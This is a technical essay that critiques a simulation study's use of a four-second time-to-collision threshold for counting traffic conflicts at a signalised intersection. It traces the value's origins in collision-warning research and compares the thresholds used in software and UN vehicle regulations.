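The baseline model had 1,041 encounters under four seconds, and the improved model had 1,047. Red-light violations also hardly changed, at about 15% of vehicles, while mid-intersection stops fell from 47 to 1. The researchers conclude that the improved model "virtually eliminates" these stops but that the number of concerning encounters remains high.

Ranjan and colleagues give separate figures for eleven movements, such as left turns from the eastbound lane. Adding these up by approach shows that the stable totals conceal large shifts. In each cell, the baseline comes first and the improved model second:

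| Approach | Vehicles | Red-light violations | Mid-intersection stops | Pre-stopbar stops | Encounters under 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 319 | 109 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 21 → 111 | 166 → 399 |
| Northbound | 359 | 25 → 0 | 4 → 1 | 136 → 82 | 585 → 448 |
| Westbound | 348 | 22 → 152 | 43 → 0 | 57 → 4 | 290 → 200 |
| All | 1,026 | 156 → 152 | 47 → 1 | 214 → 197 | 1,041 → 1,047 |

The improved model ran no red lights on two approaches but far more on the third. Encounters under four seconds more than doubled on the eastbound approach and fell on the other two. The totals barely changed because these increases and decreases happened to offset each other.

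The eastbound left turns are the clearest case. In both runs, 102 vehicles made this turn. With the baseline, 37 of them ran a red light, and there were 55 encounters under four seconds. With the improved model, none ran a red light, but there were 139 encounters. For eastbound right turns, violations fell from 49 to 0 while encounters rose from 37 to 139. For westbound right turns, violations rose from 0 to 69 while encounters fell from 89 to 57. If the count measured danger, the westbound right turns would have become safer when most of the drivers started running red lights.

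A more likely explanation is that cars form queues once they obey the signal, and each new arrival has to brake behind the last one. A car that runs a red light doesn't stop behind anyone. Some of the increase could also come from a real fault, since Ranjan and colleagues observed that vehicles in a queue often failed to move off quickly enough when it cleared, which blocked the lane. Pre-stopbar stops among the eastbound left turns rose from 13 to 69. On all three approaches, encounters under four seconds moved in the same direction as pre-stopbar stops. Three approaches are too few to establish the link, but the pattern suggests that the count depends heavily on how often vehicles stop.

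Some movements are not directly comparable because vehicles going straight could use different lanes in the two runs. For example, the eastbound lane reserved for them carried 27 vehicles with the baseline and 57 with the improved model, so part of the rise from 9 encounters to 36 in that lane comes from extra traffic. Comparing by approach is fairer because the number of vehicles going straight from the eastbound and westbound approaches is the same in both runs when both lanes are counted.

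The study reports only one run for each version, so we cannot tell how much the count would vary by chance. It also does not report minimum TTC values. An encounter that reached 3.9 seconds and a collision would each add one to the total. The study does not give a count at any other threshold, or the number of encounters that SUMO's own drivers would have had in the same traffic.

### An ordinary stop behind a queue

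The missing count for SUMO's drivers matters because careful driving produces low TTC values too. Suppose a car brakes at a constant rate a and stops a distance s behind a stationary queue. While its speed is v, it still needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the gap to the queue is s + v²/(2a). The queue is not moving, so the closing speed is v:

TTC = (s + v²/(2a)) / v = s/v + v/(2a)

As the car slows, s/v grows and v/(2a) shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the speed at which TTC is lowest, v = √(2as). Putting this back into the formula gives

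minimum TTC = √(2s/a)

The car's speed before braking does not appear in the result, provided that it was above √(2as). With gentle braking of 2 m/s² and a final gap of 2 m, the minimum is √2, or about 1.4 seconds:

| Speed | Gap to the queue | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 27 m | 2.7 s |
| 6 m/s | 11 m | 1.8 s |
| 4 m/s | 6 m | 1.5 s |
| 2.8 m/s | 4 m | 1.4 s |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 s |
| 1 m/s | 2.25 m | 2.3 s |

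The encounter counts at a threshold of four seconds, and also at SUMO's default of three, even though the driver never has to brake harder than planned. To keep TTC at four seconds or more with the same final gap, the driver could brake at no more than 0.25 m/s². From 10 m/s, the driver would have to start braking 200 m before the stopping point and would take 40 seconds to stop. Practically every normal stop behind a stationary car is therefore an encounter under four seconds. In real stops, drivers ease off the brake at the end and the car in front is often still rolling, which lowers the closing speed and raises the TTC. But the calculated minimum is so far below four seconds that many of these stops would still count.

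The way the device pairs vehicles can cause it to count one stop several times. If the queue consists of 4.5 m cars standing 2 m apart, the arriving car stops 8.5 m behind the second-last car and 15 m behind the one before that. The same formula gives minimum TTCs of 2.9 and 3.9 seconds for these pairs. A single gentle stop can therefore produce three encounters under four seconds, even though the arriving car could not have reached the two cars farther ahead without first hitting the last one.

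A rough calculation shows that ordinary queueing could account for most of the published count. A queue that grows to three cars produces three encounters. One occurs when the second car stops and two when the third does. If all three cars carry devices, the log contains six records. About 175 such queues would produce 1,050 records, roughly the published total, and would involve only 525 of the 1,026 vehicles. The signals go through about 44 cycles in 4,000 seconds, which gives about 355 chances for a queue to form across the eight lanes. This is not an estimate of the true share, because nobody knows how many queues formed or how the researchers handled duplicates.

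Even a normal stop at a red light with nobody in front can count as a crossing encounter, because the device's TTC calculation uses distances, speeds and braking, but not the colour of the signal. If the stop line is 10 m before the path of the crossing traffic, a driver at 10 m/s who brakes at 2 m/s² starts braking 25 m before the line, or 35 m from that path. Just before braking, the car is 3.5 seconds from the path. If a car with a green light is due to reach the same point at the same time, the device can record an encounter under four seconds, although the first driver is about to stop at the line.

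TET and TIT do not solve the problem. For the stop from 10 m/s behind a stationary car, TET is about 6 seconds and TIT is about 10.6 s², more than three times the TIT of the pair that spent a full second at a TTC of 1.0 seconds. DRAC distinguishes this case better because it never exceeds the driver's braking rate of 2 m/s² during the stop, which is below SUMO's limit of 3 m/s². If the driver brakes late and hard, DRAC exceeds the limit.

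### A run with SUMO's own drivers

The most useful addition to the study would be a run of the same 4,000 seconds with SUMO's own drivers in control and the same arrival times, routes and device settings. SUMO's drivers follow rules designed for safe driving, so counting their encounters under four seconds would show how many come from normal queueing. The developers' replies suggest that the number would not be zero at an intersection with signals, where cars have to brake. In one of them, Jakob (2020), in *SSM Device*, explained that a user's log was empty because the simulated cars had followed each other safely without braking, so no measure had passed its limit.

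If SUMO's drivers had about 1,000 encounters, the published totals would be normal for this intersection; if they had 300, the models would have caused about 750 extra. The difference between totals could still mislead, because a model that runs red lights avoids some normal queueing encounters while causing abnormal ones. The comparison should therefore list encounters by movement and by type, and separate cars that stop behind a red-light queue from cars that stop behind a vehicle stalled at a green light. In the stalled case, the vehicle in front is at fault, even if the one behind brakes perfectly.

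The signal phases also respond to traffic, so a model whose vehicles stall at the line could change the length of the green phase and thus the number of cars that have to stop. Recording the signal times from the run with SUMO's drivers and replaying them in the other runs would remove this effect. Several runs with different random arrivals would then show whether a gap of six encounters is larger than chance variation.

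The researcher should also count each pair once, pair each car only with the nearest one ahead, and publish the minimum TTC of every encounter. The device already records this minimum, the type of encounter and the ego's speed at that moment. Readers can't tell from the published count whether a car was rolling up to a queue at 3 m/s or heading for crossing traffic at 15 m/s, but they could with these records.

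## Where the four-second threshold comes from

Ranjan and colleagues cite one paper for their four-second threshold, *Comparing time to collision and time headway as safety criteria* by Ramezani-Khansari, Moghadas Nejad and Moogehi (2021). That paper attributes the value to a 1997 book chapter by Hirst and Graham on the format and presentation of collision warnings. Other papers attribute it to van der Horst (1991) or Farber (1991). The threshold goes back to research from around 1990 on in-car systems that warn drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead.

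### The 2021 simulator study

Ramezani-Khansari and colleagues studied how TTC and time headway are related when a driver decides that the vehicle ahead is too close. At a university in Tehran, 118 people drove in a simulator on an arterial road with four lanes in each direction. The researchers recorded the headway whenever a driver braked or slowed noticeably behind another vehicle. They kept only the moments when the driver was going faster than 50 km/h, the two vehicles' speeds differed by more than 10 km/h, and the slowing made the gap begin to grow. They also excluded TTC values above 20 seconds.

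Headway at braking rose with TTC and then levelled off at about 1.5 seconds. The researchers divided the data into three ranges:

| TTC | Correlation between TTC and headway | Average headway at braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 s | 0.62 | 0.7 s |
| 4 to 16 s | 0.31 | 1.2 s |
| 16 to 20 s | −0.06 | 1.6 s |

They chose the boundaries at 4 and 16 seconds by "intuitive judgment" and calculated the correlations afterwards. They think the large difference between the correlations above and below four seconds supports that threshold.

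This support is weak. The paper compares no other boundaries, so a cut at three or six seconds might have produced a similar difference. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions of the two measures, because both depend on the gap between the cars. The time gap equals TTC multiplied by the closing speed and divided by the follower's speed. For a car driving at 100 km/h behind one driving at 80 km/h, a TTC of four seconds always means a time gap of 0.8 seconds. Even a perfect correlation between two measures of closeness could not show where danger begins, which would require comparing TTC with crashes or near misses.

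Their main conclusion was that drivers judge risk mainly by headway, because once the headway at braking had reached about 1.5 seconds, it hardly changed as TTC increased further. They also write that car-following has no definite TTC threshold and, citing Saffarzadeh and colleagues, that researchers have chosen values from 0.5 to 10 seconds.

The four-second value was in the literature before the Tehran simulator experiment. According to Ramezani-Khansari and colleagues, Hirst and Graham reported that a TTC of four seconds could separate drivers who are unintentionally in a dangerous situation from drivers who are still in control.

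### Braking time plus reaction time

Sultan and McDonald, in *Assessing The Safety Benefit of Automatic Collision Avoidance Systems*, attribute the four-second threshold to van der Horst's 1991 paper, *Time-to-collision as a cue for decision-making in braking*, and describe it as the border between safe and uncomfortable situations. They add that Farber supported it in a report on designing distance warnings from the user's point of view. The abstract of van der Horst's paper describes a braking experiment but does not mention four seconds. Van der Horst and Hogema calculate the threshold from that experiment in *Time-to-collision and collision avoidance systems* (1994), a chapter of the Dutch collection *Verkeersgedrag in onderzoek*.

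In the experiment, drivers approached a stationary polystyrene model of the back of a car. Some were told to brake normally, starting at the last moment they thought they could stop safely. Others were told to brake hard, starting at the last moment they could still stop just in front of the model. Drivers braking normally started at an average TTC of 2.5 seconds. The minimum TTC during the approach averaged about 1.1 seconds, regardless of speed or instruction.

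A driver who is not paying attention needs time to react before braking. Van der Horst and Hogema allowed 1.5 seconds for this, including the time to move the foot from the accelerator to the brake:

TTC at warning = 2.5 s + 1.5 s = 4.0 s

A driver who receives the warning at four seconds therefore has 2.5 seconds left when the braking starts. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the constant braking needed to avoid contact is then the closing speed divided by five seconds:

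| Closing speed | Gap at the warning | Gap when braking starts | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 20 m | 12.5 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 33 m | 21 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 56 m | 35 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) | 111 m | 69 m | 5.6 m/s² |

In the first row, a follower at 15 m/s is 20 m behind a leader at 10 m/s. The follower's driver can wait 1.5 seconds and still avoid contact by braking very gently. A driver heading for a stationary car at 100 km/h has the same TTC but has to brake hard. Sultan and McDonald similarly object to any fixed TTC threshold because slowing down from a higher speed takes longer at the same rate of braking. Drivers seem to allow for this in part. Van der Horst (1989), in *Time-to-collision as a measure for critical behaviour in traffic*, reported that drivers started braking at a higher TTC when they were going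 faster, but the increase was smaller than a constant rate of braking would require.

Van der Horst and Hogema treated the values from the experiment as absolute minimums for activating a warning system, because the drivers had been told to brake as late as possible and people in real traffic try to avoid having to do that. By this reasoning, a time-to-collision of about four seconds is the latest useful moment for a warning.

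### Disagreement over when to warn

Any warning system has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Janssen (1989), in *The impact of collision avoidance systems on driver behavior and traffic safety*, estimated that an average driver in a Western country has a collision every four or five years, counting those that only damage property. An ideal system would sound only for those collisions, and perhaps for a few narrow escapes. Warning earlier gives drivers more time to avoid a collision but makes each warning less likely to be justified. Most early warnings turn out to be unnecessary, and drivers stop trusting the system.

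Janssen preferred TTC as the trigger because it would cause fewer alarms than the alternatives. If the follower drives at 100 km/h and the leader at 80 km/h, an alarm with a TTC limit of two seconds sounds at a gap of 11 m. Janssen also considered a worst-case rule, which assumes the leader could brake with full force at any moment. With his values of 7 m/s² for braking and one second for reaction time, that alarm sounds at 48 m.

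Janssen and Nilsson tested the four-second value in a driving simulator in 1990. They compared it with a worst-case rule and combined each with a buzzer, a red light or an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the driver's foot. A seventh system projected a red line onto the windscreen to show the current braking distance. Janssen and Thomas tested the four-second value again in 1994, in daylight, darkness and fog. According to van der Horst and Hogema, the four-second limit with the active pedal gave the best results in both experiments, because it did not cause the undesirable changes in driving that most of the other systems did. But they point out that four seconds was the only TTC value anyone had tried in such a system, so it was unclear whether another value would work better.

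Other results from the period suggest that four seconds may be too late. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Nilsson, Alm and Janssen (1991) tested forty people in an advanced driving simulator to study how drivers respond when a system takes over more or less of the task of avoiding a collision. They measured the participants' driving, workload and opinions of the systems. According to Sultan and McDonald, the participants' ratings indicated that four seconds may be "too short". Sultan and McDonald also report that Hirst and Graham found fewer false alarms at three seconds, but that this setting sometimes missed critical situations. That may be why Hirst and Graham came to be cited in support of four.

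Van der Horst and Hogema preferred 4.5 to 5 seconds, based on a simulator study of driving in fog. In that study, 32 people drove on a motorway and came up behind slower vehicles, which appeared at the limit of visibility. The visible distance divided by the closing speed gives the TTC at the moment when the slower vehicle appeared. The minimum TTC during the approach depended on this starting value:

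minimum TTC = 0.80 × starting TTC − 2.58 s

The researchers then worked backwards from two minimum values, the 1.1 seconds from the braking experiment and the 1.5 seconds that conflict researchers use to separate critical encounters from normal ones. The equation gives starting values of 4.6 and 5.1 seconds, which they rounded to 4.5 and 5. For a starting TTC of four seconds, it gives a minimum of only 0.6 seconds.

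Slow reactions explain part of the difference from the original four seconds. According to another equation from the same study, a driver who first sees the slower vehicle at a TTC of five seconds takes two seconds to lift the foot off the accelerator, by which time the TTC is 3.0 seconds. The earlier calculation allowed only 1.5 seconds for the whole reaction, including reaching the brake.

However, little direct evidence supports the recommended range. Visibility in the fog was 40, 80 or 120 m, and the closing speed was 20 or 40 km/h. In daylight, the shortest starting TTC was therefore 3.6 seconds and the next shortest was 7.2 seconds, so both recommended values fall between these two. Van der Horst and Hogema said only that the range was worth investigating further.

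Sultan and McDonald tested the four-second value against emergency braking on a test track. Six drivers, each with at least five years' experience, followed a lightweight dummy car towed by another vehicle. During about twenty laps, the towing vehicle braked hard three times, from 60, 45 and 30 mph (97, 72 and 48 km/h). The drivers did not know the purpose of the experiment. Their minimum TTC averaged 2.4 seconds. All but two of their responses came before TTC had fallen to four seconds. Sultan and McDonald calculated that a four-second warning would typically have come at least half a second after the driver reacted. A limit of seven or eight seconds would have given an earlier warning, but they expected it to cause so many false alarms that drivers would switch the system off.

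They concluded that a warning based mainly on TTC might have no noticeable safety benefit. This may be too pessimistic, because the drivers who most need a warning are those not watching the road. The drivers on the track had just practised emergency stops, and Sultan and McDonald suspected that they were more alert than usual. Even so, one reacted within 0.8 seconds and still hit the dummy car, and others had to swerve around it. Sultan and McDonald considered time headway the main factor in avoiding a collision, since the driver largely controls it before the car ahead brakes.

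Sultan and McDonald also describe a driving simulator study by Hogema and Janssen (1996), which reported minimum TTC values instead of warning times. People approached the back of a queue with and without adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The minimum TTC was 3.5 seconds without assistance and 2.6 seconds with it, and the lower value was considered a safety concern. This result fits Janssen's 1989 warning that drivers might leave themselves less room if they relied on a system to protect them. Both minimums are below the Florida study's threshold.

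### The 1.5-second tradition

Van der Horst and Hogema write that researchers who observe conflicts at intersections generally count an encounter as a conflict only if its minimum TTC is below 1.5 seconds, which is much lower than the four-second threshold. Trained observers could apply this limit fairly consistently, and van der Horst found that such low values were very rare when he analysed all the encounters at an intersection over a period of time.

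Van der Horst did much of this work. In 1984 he published an analysis of the video recordings from the Malmö comparison of conflict techniques. In his 1990 thesis, *A time-based analysis of road user behaviour in normal and critical encounters*, he tried to identify what distinguishes the two kinds of encounter. Hydén's 1987 thesis on the Swedish technique is the other work usually cited for 1.5 seconds.

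Janssen cites both researchers as evidence that a TTC of 1.5 seconds separates situations that have unintentionally become critical from those that have not. Ramezani-Khansari and colleagues describe Hirst and Graham's four-second value in almost the same terms. If both values applied to the minimum TTC of an encounter, they would contradict each other, because an encounter with a minimum of three seconds would be unintentionally critical under the four-second threshold but normal driving under the 1.5-second one.

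The contradiction disappears once each number is matched to the moment when the TTC is measured. In the braking experiment, a driver who receives a four-second warning and then brakes normally goes through the following values:

| Moment | TTC |
|---|---|
| Warning sounds | 4.0 s |
| Driver starts braking | 2.5 s |
| TTC reaches its minimum | about 1.1 s |

The four-second threshold is used to warn drivers, so it has to leave them enough time to react and then avoid the collision. Researchers apply the 1.5-second limit after an encounter is over, to judge whether its minimum TTC was dangerously low. That minimum already reflects how quickly the driver reacted and how hard they braked, so the limit doesn't need to allow for reaction time.

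Van der Horst and Hydén both used a limit of 1.5 seconds, but van der Horst applied it to the minimum TTC and Hydén to the TTC at the start of evasive action. An encounter with a TTC of 1.5 seconds when braking starts is usually more serious than one with a minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds, but both limits are far below four seconds.

Janssen also mixed the two purposes when he suggested 1.5 seconds as the trigger for collision-avoidance systems. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the vehicles keep their speeds, they collide just as the driver's foot reaches the brake. A trigger that late could help only if the system braked by itself or the driver reacted unusually fast. Within about a year, Janssen and Nilsson were testing four seconds instead.

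The description of an unintended danger was probably transferred from 1.5 seconds to four seconds in a similar way. Both numbers appear in research on the same warning systems, so readers could easily assume that a system warns at four seconds because danger begins there. The braking experiment does not support that assumption, since the drivers who started braking at 2.5 seconds did so on purpose and believed they could stop safely.

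### Applying a warning time to an intersection

The evidence for the four-second threshold concerns human drivers approaching a vehicle or object straight ahead. When one vehicle follows another, a four-second warning system would sound at least once in any encounter with a minimum TTC under four seconds. Ranjan and colleagues' count therefore resembles a count of alarms, and Janssen expected most alarms from any reasonable system to be false. A designer can accept false alarms because an unnecessary warning does little harm compared with a crash, but they inflate the result when a researcher counts alarms to measure danger.

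Nobody in the simulation receives a warning, so the allowance for reaction time also has no purpose in such a count. Applying a warning time to the minimum TTC treats every encounter as if the driver had not yet reacted, even if the car had been slowing smoothly for several seconds.

The speeds also differ. Ramezani-Khansari and colleagues studied only drivers going faster than 50 km/h, but a car that stops gently behind a queue at a signal reaches its minimum TTC at about 10 km/h.

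The four-second value has even less support for crossing and turning traffic. The calculation assumes that the driver must slow to the speed of whatever is ahead. At a crossing, a slight change of speed may be enough for one vehicle to pass behind the other, and sometimes accelerating would prevent the collision. The driver also must watch traffic from the side and judge who will give way, so 1.5 seconds may not be the right reaction time. Van der Horst (2005), in *Time related measures for modelling risk in driver behaviour*, proposed that intersection warnings use TTC together with the time left before the driver reaches the intersection and the time left before the stop line.

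The 1.5-second limit is a better starting point for judging minimum TTC, because researchers developed it from observations at intersections. But it can't simply replace the four seconds in SUMO's output, because the gentle stop behind a queue, with a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds, would still count. Van der Horst found minimums below 1.5 seconds to be very rare, which suggests that his encounters included few stops of this kind.

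In their 2026 study of signalised intersections, Ranjan and colleagues counted encounters with a TTC below one second instead of four, a threshold that excludes the gentle stop.

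## How moving the threshold changes which encounters count

If each encounter is counted once, by its minimum TTC, lowering the threshold never adds encounters. It can still change which of two models or intersections looks safer, because the same TTC can mean different levels of danger in different encounters.

### The braking needed at a given TTC

Suppose a vehicle is catching up with another at a closing speed c, and the leader keeps its speed. When the TTC equals T, the gap is c·T. If the follower now brakes at a constant rate a, the closing speed falls to zero after c/a seconds, and the gap shrinks by c²/(2a) in the meantime. To avoid contact, this distance must not exceed c·T, so the follower has to brake at a rate of at least

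a = c / (2T)

If the driver takes r seconds to react, the gap has shrunk to c·(T − r) before the braking starts, and the required rate is

a = c / (2(T − r))

The table gives the required braking in m/s², first for a driver who brakes at once and then for one who takes a second to react:

| Closing speed | TTC 4 s, no delay | TTC 4 s, 1 s delay | TTC 1.5 s, no delay | TTC 1.5 s, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
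| 5 m/s | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 m/s | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |

A driver stopping gently behind a queue brakes at about 2 m/s². *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, prohibits an automated car from making a routine lane change that would force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s². It defines a collision risk as "imminent" if braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. On a good dry road, a car can brake at about 9 m/s².

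By these standards, a TTC of four seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s is harmless even if the driver reacts late. At 20 m/s, the driver has to brake firmly. A TTC of 1.5 seconds can mean anything from a gentle stop to a crash that braking cannot prevent, depending on the closing speed and the driver's attention. An attentive driver needs to brake less hard with 1.5 seconds left at 5 m/s than with four seconds left at 20 m/s, but a two-second threshold would count only the first encounter.

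The formula without a delay gives the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), one of the measures that SUMO's device records:

DRAC = closing speed² / (2 · gap) = closing speed / (2 · TTC)

*HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised intersections, describes the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) as a more direct measure of the evasive action required. A DRAC limit works like a TTC threshold that rises with closing speed. SUMO's default limit of 3 m/s² equals a TTC threshold of 0.8 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s, 1.7 seconds at 10 m/s and 3.3 seconds at 20 m/s.

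DRAC still needs a threshold, and it assumes the leader keeps its speed and the follower reacts instantly. It also applies only to vehicles moving along the same line. At a crossing, a driver may need to slow only slightly to pass behind the other car.

### Two models ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a researcher runs two trajectory models in the same simulated traffic. Model A produces six encounters, with minimum TTCs of 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 seconds. Model B produces five, with minimums of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 4.2 and 4.5 seconds.

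| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 3 |
| 3.0 s | 0 | 3 |
| 3.6 s | 3 | 3 |
| 4.0 s | 6 | 3 |
| 5.0 s | 6 | 5 |

Model A has twice as many encounters as model B under a four-second threshold, but only model B has any under a 1.5-second threshold. Most people would worry more about model B, whose vehicles came within about a second of a collision three times, although its closing speeds could change that judgement. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make either model look safer.

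The ranking can reverse like this only if the two sets of counts cross, as they do here at about 3.6 seconds. If one model had fewer encounters at every threshold, changing the threshold would affect the size of its lead but not the ranking. Ranjan and colleagues gave counts only at four seconds, so nobody can tell whether their two models would also be nearly equal at 1.5 seconds.

Lowering the threshold can raise the count if the software treats each unbroken stretch below the threshold as a separate encounter. Suppose a car follows another through slow traffic, and its TTC, measured once a second, is 4.4, 3.6, 2.5, 3.3, 2.4, 3.7 and 4.5 seconds. A four-second threshold gives one encounter. A three-second threshold gives two, because the TTC rises to 3.3 seconds between the two stretches. A two-second threshold gives none.

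An encounter can be counted twice if TTC rises above the threshold partway through, even if a noisy speed measurement raises it for only a single frame. SUMO's device mostly avoids this problem because it evaluates each encounter by its minimum TTC. With other software, the analyst can merge stretches of low TTC that involve the same two vehicles and are only a few seconds apart.

### Counts from real traffic

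Bang and colleagues counted the same traffic at eight TTC thresholds. Besides their own site in Chattanooga, they used two signalised intersections from R-LiViT, a public dataset of roadside laser scans, which numbers them 2 and 3. They compared each moving vehicle with the nearest one ahead, five times a second, and counted a pair again in every frame in which its TTC was below the threshold. A pair that stays below it for one second therefore adds five to the count. The recordings lasted 3.5, 4 and 10 minutes, so the number per 100 frames, in brackets, is the fairer comparison:

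| Threshold | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Chattanooga |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 192 (18) | 168 (14) | 169 (6) |
| 1.0 s | 406 (39) | 520 (43) | 753 (25) |
| 1.5 s | 597 (57) | 800 (67) | 1,190 (40) |
| 2.0 s | 756 (72) | 1,041 (87) | 1,553 (52) |
| 3.0 s | 1,082 (103) | 1,359 (113) | 2,320 (77) |
| 4.0 s | 1,353 (129) | 1,575 (131) | 2,861 (95) |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to four seconds multiplied the counts by 2.0 to 2.4. The threshold also affected which site had the higher rate. It was intersection 2 at half a second and intersection 3 from one second upwards, though the two were almost equal at four seconds. The four-second figures alone therefore do not show that the lowest times-to-collision were more common at intersection 2.

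The counts also show no natural border between dangerous and harmless TTC values. At intersection 2, each half-second increase in the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds added 150 to 167 encounters. The total climbed steadily, without the gap or sudden jump that might appear if danger began at a particular TTC.

Which intersection looks worse also depends on whether pairs of vehicles or frames are counted. At a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the 597 frame counts at intersection 2 came from 284 pairs, and the 800 at intersection 3 came from 307. Intersection 2 had more pairs per minute, about 81 compared with 77, but intersection 3 looks worse by frames because its pairs stayed below the threshold longer, for about half a second on average.

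Eighty pairs a minute can't all be near misses, and some are probably cars closing up in a queue. The printed formula, like the one in Ranjan and colleagues' paper, divides the gap by the absolute difference in speed, so it gives a finite TTC even when the leader is pulling away. If the software follows this formula, the totals are too high at every threshold.

Bang and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds, partly because it kept the average below one conflict per frame at all three sites. This is a sensible way to limit alerts, but the average depends on how many vehicles are in view. In Chattanooga, it was still below one at four seconds, so four seconds would also have met this criterion there.

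The count based on their predicted post-encroachment time hardly changed with the threshold. At intersection 2, it rose only from 597 to 639 as the limit went from 0.5 to 2.4 seconds. Many of the values were zero for artificial reasons, so this stability does not make the measure more trustworthy. For example, the system assigns zero if a vehicle has not left the shared area by the end of the 2.4-second forecast.

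The threshold also strongly affected the results in two studies of other kinds of traffic. *hia-gat* (2026) trained a network to recognise risky moments on freeways. About 5% to 14% of frames counted as risky with a TTC limit of 0.5 seconds, compared with 30% to 58% with a limit of 1.5 seconds for TTC or two seconds for PET. A network trained on labels from the higher limits may therefore learn to treat more than half of all frames as risky.

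*On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact of a single discretionary lane change* (2024) varied the threshold from 2.5 to 6.5 seconds to see how often a lane change made the traffic behind less safe. On all five of the study's measures, the share of lane changes that did so rose with the threshold. At the chosen threshold of 4.5 seconds, the share was between 17% and 35%, depending on the measure.

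The threshold's effect also depends on how the analyst computes TTC. In the Orlando drone study, lowering the threshold from three seconds to two cut the number of pairs by roughly half when the researchers treated vehicles as boxes, but by nearly 90% when they used centre points.

### Thresholds in software, research and regulations

According to Bang and colleagues, 1.5 seconds is the standard TTC criterion in the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), the FHWA's conflict software. *Criticality Metrics* lists 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds as values that researchers have used to sort data, and 1.22 seconds as a limit for critical situations. The 2023 review *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* gives a range of one to four seconds. It warns that using one threshold in different traffic conditions can easily make a road look safer or more dangerous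 than it is.

Some researchers derive a threshold from the data instead. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to find where unusually low values begin. The threshold was 1.57 seconds for ordinary TTC but 1.10 seconds for a version that includes changing acceleration, so a threshold chosen for one formula can't be used for another. The method identifies rare values, but showing that they are dangerous would require a comparison with crashes.

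Vehicle regulations use TTC differently, because they specify what a system must do at a given moment. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014) covers emergency braking in lorries and buses. In its tests, a vehicle approaches a stationary or slower car at 80 km/h, and emergency braking may not begin until TTC falls to 3.0 seconds. If the car is stationary, avoiding it from that point requires a deceleration of 3.7 m/s². The regulation defines emergency braking as a demand for at least 4 m/s², so the limit prevents the system from braking hard before it has to. These rules are from the older 01 series, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* also lists an 02 series, with a supplement in force since September 2023.

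UN Regulation No. 152, reproduced in the Australian Government's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), covers emergency braking systems in cars and vans. It requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s² and limits the speed at which the vehicle may still hit the target, but it sets no TTC at which the system must brake. When the closing speed is too high for the system to avoid the collision, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts, if it can predict the collision that early.

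The tests in Regulation No. 152 begin at a TTC of at least four seconds to give the test car a steady approach before the system reacts. This starting point is not evidence for the four-second threshold. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² could start braking from 40 km/h at a TTC of about 0.6 seconds and still avoid a stationary car.

The lane-keeping regulation states a limit that depends on closing speed. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it when

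TTC > c / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The regulation's limit is the braking formula with a delay, solved for T, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. It is 0.8 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 2.0 seconds at 20 m/s. The limit applies when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Under the regulation, a collision may be unavoidable if the time-to-collision is below the limit.

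| Where the value appears | TTC | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SSAM | 1.5 s | Counting conflicts |
| SUMO's device | 3.0 s by default | Selecting encounters to save |
| Criticality Metrics | 1, 1.22, 1.5 and 3 s | Finding critical situations in data |
| *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* | 1 to 4 s | Measuring conflicts |
| UN Regulation No. 131, 01 series | 3.0 s | Earliest emergency braking by lorries and buses |
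| UN Regulation No. 152 | No fixed value | Warning and emergency braking in cars and vans |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 0.8 s at 5 m/s, 2.0 s at 20 m/s | Cut-ins that an automated car must avoid hitting |

None of the regulations treats a TTC under four seconds as dangerous in itself. Regulation No. 152 even describes ordinary manoeuvres with low TTC values, which manufacturers must consider so that their systems do not brake for no reason. The values below are upper limits from its examples:

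| Manoeuvre | TTC when the turn or lane change begins | TTC when the paths no longer overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Turning in front of a stopped oncoming car | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |
| Driving straight on behind a car that turns off | 4.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Rounding a tight bend with a parked car beyond the barrier | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Changing lanes before a roadworks sign | 4.2 s | 3.3 s |

All four fall below four seconds, although nobody is about to crash. The first two are everyday events at an intersection.

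### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dangerous encounter that the threshold leaves out. A false alarm is a harmless one that it includes. Suppose an analyst somehow knew that 10 of 1,000 encounters were dangerous, and found the following, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Threshold | Dangerous encounters counted | Misses | False alarms | Dangerous share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
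| 4.0 s | 9 | 1 | 400 | 2% |
| 1.5 s | 6 | 4 | 50 | 11% |

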